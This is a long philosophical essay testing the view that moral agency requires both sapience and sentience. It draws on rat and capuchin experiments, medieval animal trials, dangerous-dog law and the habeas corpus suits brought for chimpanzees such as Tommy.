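# Hard cases and legal objections for the view that moral agency rests on sapience and sentience

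## What the theory says and what would count against it

A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. Almost every adult human is one, and a thermostat is not. Moral philosophers have long asked what makes the difference. The question is also debated in machine ethics, which studies whether machines could have duties of their own or only serve as tools for people who do. One answer in that field is that anything, including a machine, is a moral agent only if it can both reason about what it does (sapience) and feel (sentience).

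The theory has no single founding text, and the people who rely on it do not all mean the same thing by it. It appears in some of the views that Müller (2020) surveys in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. The most demanding proposal he lists for building a machine with its own ethics is a full morality that comes with full intelligence and sentience. He also remarks that philosophers usually tie the personhood of a responsible agent to free will and phenomenal consciousness (there being something it is like to be that agent). He reports these views without arguing for them.

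### Two words from a different debate

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky give rough definitions of sentience and sapience. They define sentience as the capacity for phenomenal experience or qualia, the felt side of mental life, such as the capacity to feel pain and suffer. By sapience they mean the abilities that go with higher intelligence, among them being aware of oneself and being an agent who responds to reasons.

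Bostrom and Yudkowsky proposed sentience and sapience as criteria of moral status, not moral agency. On the definition they borrow from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a thing has moral status when it counts morally in its own right, so that there are things we may or may not do to it for its own sake. A rock has no moral status, but a mouse has some because it can suffer, and so would an AI system that could suffer. If that system also had the sapience of a normal human adult, it would have full moral status, equal to a human being's. These criteria concern what others may do to the system. The definitions of sentience and sapience do not settle whether anyone could blame the system for what it did to them.

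The questions are easy to confuse. Bostrom and Yudkowsky give "personhood" as another name for sapience, and ethicists use that word in two senses. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki notes in *Legal Personhood* (2023) that "moral person" often means much the same as "moral agent", but that some scholars also use it for beings that matter morally without being agents. Müller describes personhood as what is supposed to make someone both a bearer of duties and an object of moral concern. The definition of sapience also includes agency, so a criterion for how we should treat a being contains part of an account of what the being can do.

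There is also a short argument from moral status to moral agency. If every moral agent matters morally for its own sake, which Müller says is the normal understanding, and only sentient beings matter in that way, then every moral agent is sentient. The argument is valid, but both premises are open to dispute. Anyone who infers that feeling matters for agency because it matters for moral status needs to state and defend both premises.

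### Agents, patients and reasons

A woman finds a wallet on a bus. She would like the money, but she hands the wallet to the driver because it belongs to someone else. She is a moral agent. She acted on a moral reason, and her friends could fairly have blamed her if she had kept the money.

A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake, whether or not it is a moral agent. DeGrazia (2022) argues in *Robots with Moral Status?* that tormenting a cat for enjoyment is wrong and that the harm to the cat is reason enough to call it wrong, so the cat's interests count in their own right. Yet nobody thinks the cat does wrong when it kills a sparrow. Müller likewise holds that simple animals that feel pain but cannot make justified choices are moral patients but not moral agents.

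Reasons-responsiveness is the ability to recognise reasons for and against an act and to act accordingly. A driver who is late for work sees children near a crossing and slows down. This is a response to a reason partly because she would have kept her speed if the road had been empty and pulled over if an ambulance had been behind her. A speed limiter that cut in at the same spot would also slow the car, but it would do so whether or not there were children.

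These reasons need not be moral. A good poker player, for example, responds to many reasons during a game, and hardly any of them are moral. So a being that has the reasoning side of sapience, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe it, may still be unable to recognise moral reasons.

### Four claims, and a case against each

What passes for one theory is really four claims:

- The sapience requirement: only sapient beings are moral agents.
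- The sentience requirement: only sentient beings are moral agents.
- The sufficiency claim: any being that is both sapient and sentient is a moral agent.
- The legal claim: the law does, or should, recognise persons by the same two capacities.

Someone who accepts both requirements and the sufficiency claim believes that the moral agents are exactly the beings with both capacities:

moral agent(x) ⇔ sapient(x) and sentient(x)

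One can also accept the requirements without accepting that they are sufficient, or accept all three claims and think that the law should set its own criteria. It matters which claim is under discussion, because a case can refute one without affecting the others.

A moral agent that lacked the higher capacities would refute the sapience requirement. But if sapience includes responding to reasons, and a moral agent is by definition something that acts for moral reasons, then part of the requirement is true by definition and no animal or machine could count against it. The rest of the requirement, that a moral agent must have self-awareness and whatever else belongs to higher intelligence, is a substantive claim. A creature that helped another because the other needed help, with no conception of itself as acting, would be evidence against that part. It would still matter whether anyone could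 fairly hold the creature responsible, because the definition of a moral agent also includes responsibility.

The sentience requirement is false if there is, or could be, a moral agent that feels nothing. A merely possible example is enough, because a claim about what agency requires applies to possible agents as well as actual ones. But the example must be described in enough detail to make us confident that it would be such an agent.

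A being that reasons and feels but is not a moral agent would count against the sufficiency claim. DeGrazia's account of autonomy suggests what such a being might lack. On his view, an agent acts autonomously only if she acts intentionally, with sufficient understanding, sufficiently free of controlling influences, and in the light of her own values. Autonomy differs from moral agency, but the comparison is useful because the definitions of sapience and sentience include neither freedom from control nor the possession of values. A being might therefore be sapient and sentient but lack one or the other.

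The legal claim is both a description of existing law and a proposal about what the law should do. The description is false if any legal system recognises a person with neither sapience nor sentience, or denies personhood to someone who has both. Such examples do not refute the proposal, because its defenders can reply that those laws are bad. To refute it, one has to show that legislators have good reason to recognise persons on some other basis.

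All four claims share a weakness. Sapience comes in degrees, so a defender can always answer a difficult case by raising the threshold and saying the creature was never sapient enough. That answer is sometimes right, but if the threshold moves after each case, no case can count against the theory. The fair procedure is to set the required level of reasoning before examining a case, on grounds independent of it.

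### The grid

A being can have sapience, sentience, both or neither, which gives four cases. The entries show what the theory implies about agency in each case, and they follow the common view that sentience makes a being a moral patient.

| | Sentient | Not sentient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sapient | An adult human being: moral agent and moral patient | A hypothetical unfeeling reasoner: not a moral agent, however well it reasons |
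| Not sapient | A mouse: moral patient only | A river: neither |

According to the theory, beings without sapience (the bottom row) and beings without sentience (the right-hand column) are not moral agents, and every being in the remaining box, which has both, is one. A being outside that box counts against the theory only if it is a moral agent. It is not enough that the being exists or that we owe it something. A mouse that suffers, for example, would be a counterexample only if someone showed that the mouse is a moral agent.

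The boundaries are less clear than the table makes them look. Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves point out that human infants fail the criteria for sapience, while great apes may have some of its elements. The river's place in the table depends on a secular view of rivers, which not everyone shares.

The case of the unfeeling reasoner is ambiguous because "sentience" has more than one meaning, and this affects what the theory requires. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the word for the capacity for phenomenal experience. DeGrazia uses it more narrowly, for the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences, and he imagines a robot that is conscious but not sentient in this sense. The robot thinks consciously and has aims of a sort, but it has no moods, cannot care about anything, and finds no sensation agreeable or disagreeable. It is sentient by Bostrom and Yudkowsky's definition but not by DeGrazia's.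 Which definition the theory needs depends on the reason for requiring sentience. If the reason is that an agent must be aware of what it is doing, any conscious experience might be enough. If the reason is that an agent must care how things turn out, the robot does not meet the requirement.

### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or bear duties. Lawyers distinguish natural persons, who are human beings from birth to death, from juristic or artificial persons, such as companies and states. Kurki warns that the word "natural" can mislead, because a human being's legal personhood depends on legal decisions just as a company's does. Legal systems have at various times withheld parts of legal personhood from women, slaves and prisoners.

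Legal capacity is the power to change one's own legal position by acting, for example by making a contract. Kurki explains that in the civil-law tradition of continental Europe the phrase has usually meant the capacity to hold rights at all, which even infants have, whereas disability lawyers often use it for the power to decide about one's own affairs. The second sense is the useful one here. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, draws the same distinction between legal personhood, which is a status, and legal agency, which is the ability to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties by acting. In many countries, for example, a newborn can own a house but cannot sell it.

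Kurki calls the usual account of legal personhood the Orthodox View. On this view, a legal person is anything that holds legal rights or bears legal duties, or has the capacity to. He thinks the account breaks down once we ask what a right is. On the interest theory of rights, someone holds a right when another's duty serves her interests. On the will theory, she holds a right when she can choose whether to enforce that duty or waive it. If Maria owes Ali money, Ali has a right on both theories, because repayment is good for him and he can waive the debt. The theories give different results for beings that have interests but make no legal choices. An animal protected by a welfare statute holds rights on the interest theory, so the Orthodox View makes it a legal person, but lawyers don't classify animals that way. The will theory avoids that result, but *Why Things Can Hold Rights*, another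 piece by Kurki, observes that it leaves infants with no rights at all, so they would not be legal persons.

Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate entitlements and burdens, much as lawyers often treat ownership. A being can have only some of these "incidents" of legal personhood, and no single one is necessary. Kurki sorts them by whether they require a capacity to act.

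| Passive incidents | Active incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Power to manage one's own rights without a representative, for example by making contracts |
| Capacity to own property and to benefit from contracts | Legal responsibility in criminal law, tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) and elsewhere |
| Immunity from becoming someone's property | |
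| Standing in court, victim status in criminal law, and recognition of harms | |

An infant in a typical Western country has everything in the passive column. If someone injures her, a representative can sue in her name. An adult of sound mind also has everything in the active column, so she runs her own affairs and is legally responsible for what she does. The theory can also describe cases in between without paradox. Kurki imagines a woman, Solveig, who may own property and sign contracts but whom anyone may kill without consequence, and he finds it strange to call her a legal person because she can sign contracts. Outlaws in medieval England and Sweden lost their rights, but nobody could own them, so they were neither persons nor things.

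He also distinguishes the legal person from what he calls a legal platform, a named set of rights and duties. Jane Smith, for example, has one platform in her own name. If she sets up a one-woman company, she gets a second, which she can sell. Some of what lawyers call persons may be platforms of this kind that human beings operate.

Kurki concedes that the theory is harder to explain than the Orthodox View and leaves the border between persons and nonpersons blurred. The legal scholar Raffael Fasel has suggested keeping a simple definition that ties personhood to fundamental rights, so that minor protections would not count. Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, complains that Kurki never addresses why we need the concept of legal personhood.

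The division between passive and active incidents is very useful for testing a theory of moral agency, whatever its merits as jurisprudence. The passive incidents protect a being, as befits a moral patient, and a court that grants them has said little about whether the being can act for moral reasons. Responsibility and the power to contract, which are active incidents, at least concern what the being can do. If legal practice bears on moral agency at all, it does so mainly through the active incidents, above all criminal responsibility, meaning fitness for blame and punishment by a criminal court for a particular act.

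### Can a court ruling be evidence about morality?

Müller calls the legal status of robots "a wholly separate issue" from their moral agency, and there is much to support this view, since law serves practical purposes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note in passing that judges follow old precedents an engineer would discard because people need a predictable environment in which to plan their lives, which a legal system can provide without getting every answer right. Legislators may create a legal person for its economic effects, to settle who may sue, or out of respect for a religious belief. Kurki, following the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, distinguishes these instrumental reasons from intrinsic ones, where a being gets the status because it deserves it.

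Kurki's earlier chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019), gives two examples of how far the active incidents can be separated from moral agency. In the first, a business can sensibly sign a contract with an AI system if it can rely on the system to adjust its future behaviour to the terms, whether or not the system experiences anything while doing so. Kurki allows that a moral contract might require felt mental states, but a legal one does not.

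The other example is an AI system that trades shares and considers using inside information. It understands the law and treats the penalty as a cost. In the simplest version, it breaks the law whenever its gain g is greater than p × s, where p is the chance of detection and s is the size of the penalty. A legislature that makes the system liable, and gives it property to pay from, raises p × s and so reduces insider trading. One can support this rule without thinking the system blameworthy. So a statute that punished such a machine would be poor evidence that the machine was a moral agent, and if the machine felt nothing, the statute would not count against the sentience requirement. Fourie argues more generally that a system's actions can have legal consequences even if the system falls well short of moral agency.

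Legal theorists also disagree about whether legal personhood must reflect anything outside the law. Ngaire Naffine, whose terms Kurki discusses, distinguishes legalists, who treat the legal person as a construct of law with no natural limits, from realists, who think the law ought to find and reflect persons who exist independently of it. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales state the legalist position bluntly when they say that an AI system needs only the decision of some legal authority to be a legal person. If legalists are right, no legal person can be a counterexample to a claim about moral agency, but a single legal person that cannot feel would refute the descriptive half of the legal claim.

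The natural law theorist John Finnis takes the realist side. He argues that courts should start from a just account of who is a person, even before turning to the constitutional text, and interpret the text to fit that account as far as possible. On this view, a ruling that departs from the true account is mistaken, so it can't refute that account. The theory's defender therefore seems able to dismiss contrary rulings whether or not realism is right.

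Kurki takes a position between these two. He doubts that a legislature could grant legal personhood to a sip of coffee he once took, because it is hard to see what such a law would mean. On his view, a legal person must at least have interests, and an active legal person must also be capable of rational and intentional action. A statute that seems to grant legal personhood to something that doesn't meet these conditions may be valid law and still be best explained as doing something else. The law's categories are therefore still connected to facts about beings, but only loosely, because the capacity for rational action that Kurki requires is much less than moral agency.

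The argument for taking law seriously begins with its experience of blame. For centuries, criminal courts have had to decide whether particular defendants were fit for punishment. The defendant's liberty or life depended on the answer, opposing lawyers attacked each other's reasoning, and in many systems judges left written reasons that later judges could reject. Philosophers, by contrast, mostly test theories of agency on invented examples about a paragraph long. Kurki quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's remark that criminal law presupposes rational agents and that we may then ask what else it presupposes about persons. If courts in different places and periods, with different statutes, kept arriving at the same presuppositions, defenders of a moral theory that contradicted them would need to explain the conflict.

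The same history contains much injustice about who counted as a person, so a court's authority alone doesn't settle who is a moral agent. A ruling is evidence about moral agency to the extent that the court based it on what the defendant could understand and control, and it is much weaker evidence if the court based it on deterrence, compensation or administrative convenience.

Decisions to excuse are probably better evidence than decisions to punish. There are many practical reasons to make something liable whether or not it deserves blame, as the share-trading machine shows, but fewer to excuse a defendant whom the public wants punished. Even then, the court's reason may be practical, since the threat of punishment cannot deter someone who does not understand it.

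## Animals that help one another, and animals put on trial

Animals are the natural test of the sapience requirement, the claim that only sapient beings are moral agents. Many animals feel, few if any reason as an adult human does, and some seem to help one another out of concern. In this section, sapience always includes some awareness of oneself as acting and some ability to weigh reasons for or against an act. Most people would say that a rat does not meet this standard.

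### Rats that open doors

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put one rat in an open arena and shut its cagemate in a tube in the middle. The free rat could tip the tube's door over by pushing hard enough, but was not trained to do this. Each pair had one session a day for twelve days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway so that the rat would not learn to give up. Openings after that point did not count.

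Thirty rats each faced a cagemate trapped in a tube. Of the forty controls, twenty had an empty tube, eight had a tube with a toy rat in it, and twelve had an empty tube and an untrapped cagemate behind a perforated screen. By the last days, 23 of the 30 rats with a trapped cagemate were regularly opening the tube's door within minutes, compared with 5 of the 40 controls. Learning to open it took about a week. At first the rats froze when the door fell, but later they opened it the same way each time without freezing, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

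In a second test, nine rats had two tubes to open, one holding a cagemate and the other holding five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally fast, and in 52% of trials the freed rat got some of the chocolate. Rats with a cagemate to free ate an average of 3.5 chips, compared with 4.8 for rats whose other tube was empty.

Another explanation is that rats open the door to get company. Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues had already tested this by rebuilding the arena so that the trapped rat could only escape into a separate compartment. Nine rats that had already learned the task kept opening the door for a cagemate but stopped when the tube was empty. Critics pointed out that these rats had first learned the task in an arena where opening the door did bring company. When the critics ran the separated version first, their rats did not learn to open the door. Rats that already had the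 habit kept opening it even when this freed nobody, and trapped rats often went back into the tube after a while, which would be surprising if the tube distressed them. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues also studied a related experiment in which rats release a companion from a pool of water. They attributed the preference for freeing the wet rat to the company it offered and to the attraction of being near the pool.

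Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues have since run the separated version with new rats, keeping a divider in place for all twelve sessions (*Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, 2026). Five of eight rats became regular openers for a cagemate, as did four of eight for a stranger of an unfamiliar strain. None of the eight with an empty tube learned to open it. In a second, larger group, 31 of 56 became openers. The team also suppressed activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, in rats tested without the divider. In the early sessions these rats spent less time sniffing and following the companion they had freed, but most still learned to free it.

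That is hard to explain if company is the only motive. But the study is not an independent replication, because Ben-Ami Bartal is a co-author, and the divider was clear and perforated, so a rat could still see and smell the animal it had released. The help given to strangers also differs from the result in *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues, 2014), where rats freed strangers of their own strain but freed strangers of another strain only if they had lived with a rat of that strain. Ruzal and her co-authors suggest that a divider may make a stranger less threatening, but they leave the cause open.

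Even if the rats do not act for company, it does not follow that they act for the other rat's sake. A man who hears a baby crying through the wall may go and comfort it, or he may put in earplugs. Both acts end his own discomfort, but only the first is for the baby. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues concluded that their rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", and the experiment can't show which. Freeing the other rat is weak evidence of compassion by itself. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behaviour in ants, describes ants digging and biting at a trap much as the rats did, and few people credit ants with compassion. *Alteration of empathy-related behaviors in two strains of mice* reports that mutant mice opened the tube and then attacked the freed cagemate or took no interest in it.

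Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026), in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, doubt that more experiments will show that rats have either full empathy or none. They think rats have a variant that falls short of the full human kind, in which one person understands another's feelings, situation and state of mind and chooses a fitting response. This seems about right on present evidence. A companion's plight probably moves some rats to act, but nobody knows whether they act for the companion's sake.

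### Monkeys and unequal pay

The other famous experiment concerns fairness. In *Monkeys Reject Unequal Pay* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2003), five female capuchin monkeys handed tokens to an experimenter for pieces of cucumber. Sometimes the monkey in the next cage got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, for an identical token. The monkey still getting cucumber then became more likely to refuse the trade or reject the food, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. Many people took the result as a sign that monkeys resent unfair treatment, a response researchers call inequity aversion.

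A monkey might also refuse cucumber simply because she has just seen a grape. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, set out to separate the two explanations. They gathered the original data from 23 studies in which an animal could accept or refuse a reward, covering 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. In simplified form, their model was

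log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × c

where p is the probability that the animal refuses, and c is 1 in the condition under test and 0 otherwise. Further terms allowed the effect to vary between species, studies and individuals. If b is zero, the condition makes no difference. Otherwise it multiplies the odds of refusal by e to the power b.

| Condition tested | Estimate of b (95% interval) | Effect on the odds of refusal |
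| --- | --- | --- |
| A partner gets a better deal | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | About 1.3 times, but compatible with no effect |
| A better reward is in view, whoever gets it | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | About 1.7 times |
| A partner gets the better deal, compared with merely showing the better reward | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | None detected |

The last row matters most because it isolates the comparison with the partner. It comes from the 17 studies that included a suitable control, such as putting the grape in an empty cage. The estimate is almost zero, but the interval includes a rise of about 40% in the odds of refusal. The second and third analyses were also exploratory, meaning that the team had not committed to them before seeing the data, and neither explanation reached statistical significance for capuchins alone. Ritov and his colleagues left out the research on dogs, which mostly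 doesn't use a yes-or-no measure. They could not obtain data from seven eligible studies, though only one of those had reported inequity aversion. The meta-analysis therefore removes most of the support that this kind of experiment gave to the idea that animals have a sense of fairness, but it doesn't address other kinds of experiment.

The capuchins would make poor counterexamples even if the original interpretation were right. Objecting to one's own smaller share is not yet a moral motive. A monkey who handed back her grape because her neighbour had only cucumber would be much stronger evidence of one. Refusing also fails to make the outcome more equal, since a capuchin who rejects cucumber ends up further behind her neighbour. *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a review of that literature, contrasts these tests with the ultimatum game, in which a person who rejects a low offer leaves both players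 with nothing.

Such results are also hard to use against the sapience requirement. According to Ritov and colleagues, a monkey protesting at unfairness would have to keep track of both animals' treatment, compare the two, grasp that the experimenter could have treated them alike, and infer that the experimenter had wronged her. A monkey who could do all that would have much of what the theory means by sapience. On a simpler reading of her behaviour, she does not look like a moral agent. A counterexample would have to be an animal that understands enough to be a moral agent but not enough to count as sapient.

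### Moral motives without responsibility

In *Can Animals Be Moral?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Rowlands argues that some animals are moral subjects, meaning that moral reasons sometimes motivate them. He does not call them moral agents, because he does not think they are responsible for what they do.

Rowlands's argument relies on the idea that an emotion can respond to a fact that whoever feels it cannot put into words. A toddler who is afraid of a growling dog has no theory of danger and perhaps no concept of it, but her fear is still fitting if the dog is dangerous and misplaced if it isn't. Rowlands treats compassion the same way. An animal distressed by a companion's suffering need not think that suffering is bad. If its distress reliably responds to suffering, which is in fact bad, and moves it to help, then it acts on a moral reason even though it cannot state or examine that reason.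 On this account, the rats would be acting on a moral reason if the other rat's distress moves them, but not if they only want company or quiet.

The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard had already defended the opposite view in *Morality and the Distinctiveness of Human Action* (2006), a commentary on de Waal's work. She accepts that animals act with purposes and that many pursue them intelligently, but she thinks they are not aware of the grounds on which they act. A woman who feels like leaving a dull party can notice the wish, ask whether it is a good enough reason to hurt her host, and decide to stay. Korsgaard distinguishes reason, the ability to step back from a motive and assess it, from intelligence, and she thinks morality begins with reason. In her view, an animal that cannot ask whether it should act on an impulse is not governing itself, even when the impulse is kind.

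Rowlands answers that stepping back from a motive cannot give the control that views of this kind say animals lack. The woman's assessment of her wish to leave happens in her mind and has causes, just as the wish does. If a first-order motive can control her, so can her judgement about it. Adding a third level, from which she assesses that assessment, raises the same question again.

This is a good argument against the idea that reflection frees us from our own psychology. It is less effective against the idea that reflection makes us fit to be held responsible, because responsibility may require less than that freedom. A man snaps at a colleague, she tells him that he was unfair, and he sees that she is right and apologises. Her criticism worked by giving him a reason. An experimenter can train a rat to stop biting but cannot explain to it that the bite was uncalled for. If fair blame requires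 a being that can respond to such criticism, then some capacity to consider one's own conduct matters, whether or not that capacity is free of prior causes.

So Rowlands does not refute the sapience requirement. He separates being moved by moral reasons from being answerable for what one does, and he grants animals only the first, while the requirement concerns beings that have both. But if he is right about compassion, acting for moral reasons does not take higher intelligence, and the case for requiring sapience has to rest entirely on responsibility. Korsgaard would resist even this, since she would deny that the rat acts for a reason at all. They disagree about whether a creature must be able to recognise a reason as a reason in order to act on it, and experiments like the one with the rats are unlikely to settle that.

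Neither of them would blame a rat, but courts in late medieval and early modern Europe sometimes sentenced animals to death.

### The sow of Savigny

Shortly before Christmas 1456, in the Burgundian village of Savigny-sur-Étang, a sow killed a five-year-old boy named Jehan Martin and ate part of his body. Her six piglets were with her, covered in blood. The local authorities locked up all seven animals, and in January 1457 a prosecutor acting for the lady of Savigny brought the case before a judge, with witnesses, a notary and a lawyer from the duke of Burgundy's council.

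The notary listed the sow's owner, Jehan Bailly, as the defendant and attributed the death to his negligence. He also wrote that the sow had committed "murder and homicide", using a French word for murder that implied a deliberate killing. The court summoned Bailly three times to say why it should not punish the animals, and he declined to say anything. The judge condemned the sow. A professional executioner came from Chalon-sur-Saône, some sixty kilometres away, carted her to a tree and hanged her by the hind feet.

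The piglets had blood on them, but there was no proof that they had eaten any of the boy, so the court offered to let Bailly have them if he promised to return them if proof turned up. He refused to vouch for them. After taking further advice, the court declared them ownerless goods and gave them to the lady of Savigny.

Historians have documented more than two hundred legal actions against animals, most of them from western Europe, and they disagree about the purpose.

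- *Ignorance or vengeance.* Older writers thought that medieval people could not tell a beast's impulses from a man's motives. But prosecutions peaked between 1500 and 1700, and educated critics had objected long before. The French jurist Philippe de Beaumanoir wrote around 1283 that animals know nothing of good and evil and cannot act from malice, so courts should not hold them responsible.
- *Scripture.* The book of Exodus orders the stoning of an ox that gores someone to death. It gave courts a justification, but medieval courts hanged, burned or suffocated animals and did not stone them.
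- *Profit.* Beaumanoir suspected the lords of wanting money. Jailing a pig and hiring an executioner from another town were expensive, though.
- *Deterrence.* The audience may have been owners and parents, who would learn to watch their pigs and their children. The talk of Bailly's negligence fits this well.
- *Public order.* A solemn trial let a shaken village act together, displayed the authority of the local lord, and reaffirmed that humans rank above beasts.

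The last two explanations fit the Savigny case best, and neither requires the court to have believed that the sow understood what she had done. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone asked whether she did. The judge distinguished the sow from her piglets by the evidence of their involvement, and he did not ask whether the piglets were too young to know better. A written collection of Burgundian customs supports this reading. Under it, lords were to seize and sell an ox or a horse that had killed someone, but hang other animals by the hind feet. That distinction makes little sense as a measure of guilt and more sense if oxen and horses were too valuable to hang, although it is unclear whether courts followed it.

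The records also call for some caution, because many later accounts rely on a 1906 book by E. P. Evans. These include accounts of the supposed first case, a pig burned at Fontenay-aux-Roses near Paris in 1266. Frank, in *The Pig That Was Not Convicted of Homicide*, checked the old French text and found no mention of a charge, a trial or a sentence. He argues that Evans took the word *cour* to mean a tribunal when the grammar shows it meant a courtyard. The abbey's steward probably burned the pig there because people thought an animal that had eaten human flesh was unclean.

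The case at Savigny, where the record of the proceedings survives, was a real trial, but it is very weak evidence that a pig can be a moral agent, because the court punished the defendant without examining what it could understand or control. Hanging a sow for murder also gave pigs no protection, though some modern writers see the animal trials as precedents for the legal personhood that lawyers now seek for captive apes.

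### Dangerous dogs

For a similar event, modern law separates the question of what to do with the animal from the question of whether a person is to blame or should pay.

In England and Wales, the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 requires a court that convicts an owner because an out-of-control dog has injured someone to order the dog's destruction, unless it is satisfied that the dog would not endanger the public. The court considers the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether the owner is a fit person to have charge of it. It uses these to predict risk, not to decide whether the dog deserves to die. A gentle dog that bit once under extreme provocation may therefore be spared.

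The second question concerns the humans, and the law uses several tests of what they knew. Under the traditional common-law rule, the keeper of a domestic animal was liable for the harm it did if he knew it had a dangerous tendency unusual in its kind. Lawyers sometimes call this the one-bite rule, because the owner learns of the danger from the first bite, though other warning signs can also be enough. The Animals Act 1971 keeps a version of the rule in England and Wales. California dropped the knowledge requirement for dog bites, so a victim there can recover damages even if the owner had every reason to think the dog harmless. The criminal offence under the 1991 Act does not require such knowledge either. The dog need only have been dangerously out of control, meaning there were reasonable grounds to fear it would injure someone.

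Courts look much more closely at the owner's state of mind when assigning the gravest blame. In January 2001 two large dogs killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of her apartment building in San Francisco. A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller, one of their keepers, of second-degree murder. In *People v. Knoller* (2007) the California Supreme Court held that she must have known that her conduct endangered someone's life and gone ahead regardless. Knowing that the dogs might cause serious injury was not enough. The case went back to the trial court, which upheld the conviction the next year.

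The city had both dogs killed without a trial. Trying a person but not the dogs fits the sapience requirement, since the law blames only the party who could have understood the danger and acted on that understanding. But *Knoller* offers only modest support for the requirement, because no one argued about whether the dogs could be guilty and the court assumed they could not.

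## Lawsuits to free captive apes and elephants

Since 2013 an American organisation, the Nonhuman Rights Project, has asked judges to use habeas corpus to release chimpanzees and elephants from cages and zoos. These lawsuits raise the question of what kind of beings the animals are, which the jurors who convicted Marjorie Knoller did not need to ask about dogs.

Habeas corpus is a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. A judge issues an order, called a writ, that requires whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention, and frees the prisoner if there is no lawful ground for it. The procedure also applies to private captors. If a family locked a man in the attic, a neighbour could petition on his behalf.

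Habeas corpus suits animal advocates because a third party may file the petition and because judges, more than legislators, have determined its scope. Advocates can also use it to challenge a confinement that breaks no animal welfare law. But New York's statute offers the procedure to "a person illegally imprisoned" and does not define "person". A judge who receives a petition for a chimpanzee therefore has to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person, or find a reason not to decide that question.

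### Tommy and the duties argument

Tommy was a chimpanzee whose owners kept him on their property in Gloversville, New York. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project petitioned for his release and submitted expert statements that chimpanzees are self-aware, autonomous and capable of complex thought. The group did not claim that the owners had broken any law on keeping wild animals. A trial judge refused to start proceedings, and in December 2014 five appellate judges unanimously upheld the refusal.

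Writing for the court, Peters (2014), in *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, conceded that the lack of any precedent did not settle the matter, because the writ has always been flexible. Her main reason came from social contract theory, on which society rests on an agreement whose members accept duties and receive rights in exchange. Her argument runs like this:

1. A being can be a legal person, with a right such as the right to liberty, only if it can bear legal duties and answer for its actions.
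2. A chimpanzee cannot bear legal duties or answer for its actions.
3. So a chimpanzee is not a legal person and has no right to liberty for habeas corpus to protect.

She also relied on *Black's Law Dictionary* for the link between rights and duties. It quoted the jurist John Salmond as defining a person as any being capable of "rights and duties", but Salmond had written "rights or duties". His original wording does not support the argument, because a being with rights and no duties would count as a person.

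Peters denied that chimpanzees have the abilities a responsible agent needs, which is a court's version of the sapience requirement. Her argument adds that a being without those abilities can't have rights either, and she quoted the law professor Richard Cupp's statement that rights are "connected to moral agency". Someone can accept the sapience requirement and reject this added step, and most people who think it is wrong to torment a cat do both. In Kurki's bundle account, the step makes legal responsibility, an active incident of personhood, a condition for the protection of liberty, a passive incident.

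The ruling is weak evidence about moral agency. Peters introduced the claim that chimpanzees cannot bear duties with the words "needless to say", and she did not examine what Tommy or any other chimpanzee could understand about right and wrong. Nobody had a reason to examine this, because Tommy had not been accused of wrongdoing.

The case is a bigger problem for the sufficiency claim, that any being both sapient and sentient is a moral agent. In the discussion of rats and monkeys, sapience meant some awareness of one's own actions and some ability to weigh reasons for or against them. If the experts were right, many chimpanzees meet that standard, and chimpanzees certainly feel. If Peters was also right that they can't be held accountable for their actions, then a being can have both capacities without being a moral agent.

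A defender could reply that sapience, in the sense that matters for agency, includes responding to moral reasons, and that planning a route to some fruit does not show this. This is better than raising the threshold for sapience, the kind of adjustment that makes the theory impossible to test. The reply protects the sufficiency claim but makes it nearly trivial, because the ability to respond to moral reasons becomes part of the definition of sapience.

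### The reply from infants

The obvious objection to the duties argument is that newborn babies can't bear duties either. Philosophers call this line of thought the argument from marginal cases. A judge on New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, made the objection in 2018, when the court declined to hear an appeal on behalf of Tommy and another chimpanzee, Kiko.

Fahey (2018), in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery*, agreed with his colleagues that the court should not take the case. He would probably have voted against the chimpanzees because of the rules on repeated petitions. But he stressed that the denial was not a decision on the merits, and he thought the lower courts had reasoned badly. A mother can seek habeas corpus for her baby, or a son for a parent with dementia, without anyone first asking whether the baby or the parent can perform legal duties. Fahey concluded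 that someone can be a moral patient, and have a right to redress for wrongs, without being a moral agent.

In a footnote to the 2014 ruling, Peters acknowledged that some humans are less able to bear duties than others, but wrote that human beings "collectively" have a unique ability to do so. The appellate court that ruled against Tommy and Kiko in 2017 made a similar argument, saying that infants and comatose people are still members of the human community.

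Both answers change the argument. Originally, an individual needed a certain ability in order to have rights, but now it only needs to belong to a species whose members usually have that ability. This change brings in infants, but it needs a defence that neither court gave. People who can't do something aren't normally entitled to the benefits of doing it just because they belong to a group that generally can. For example, a blind man can't get a driving licence just because most adults can drive. Fahey thought the courts' conclusion now rested only on the fact that a chimpanzee is not human.

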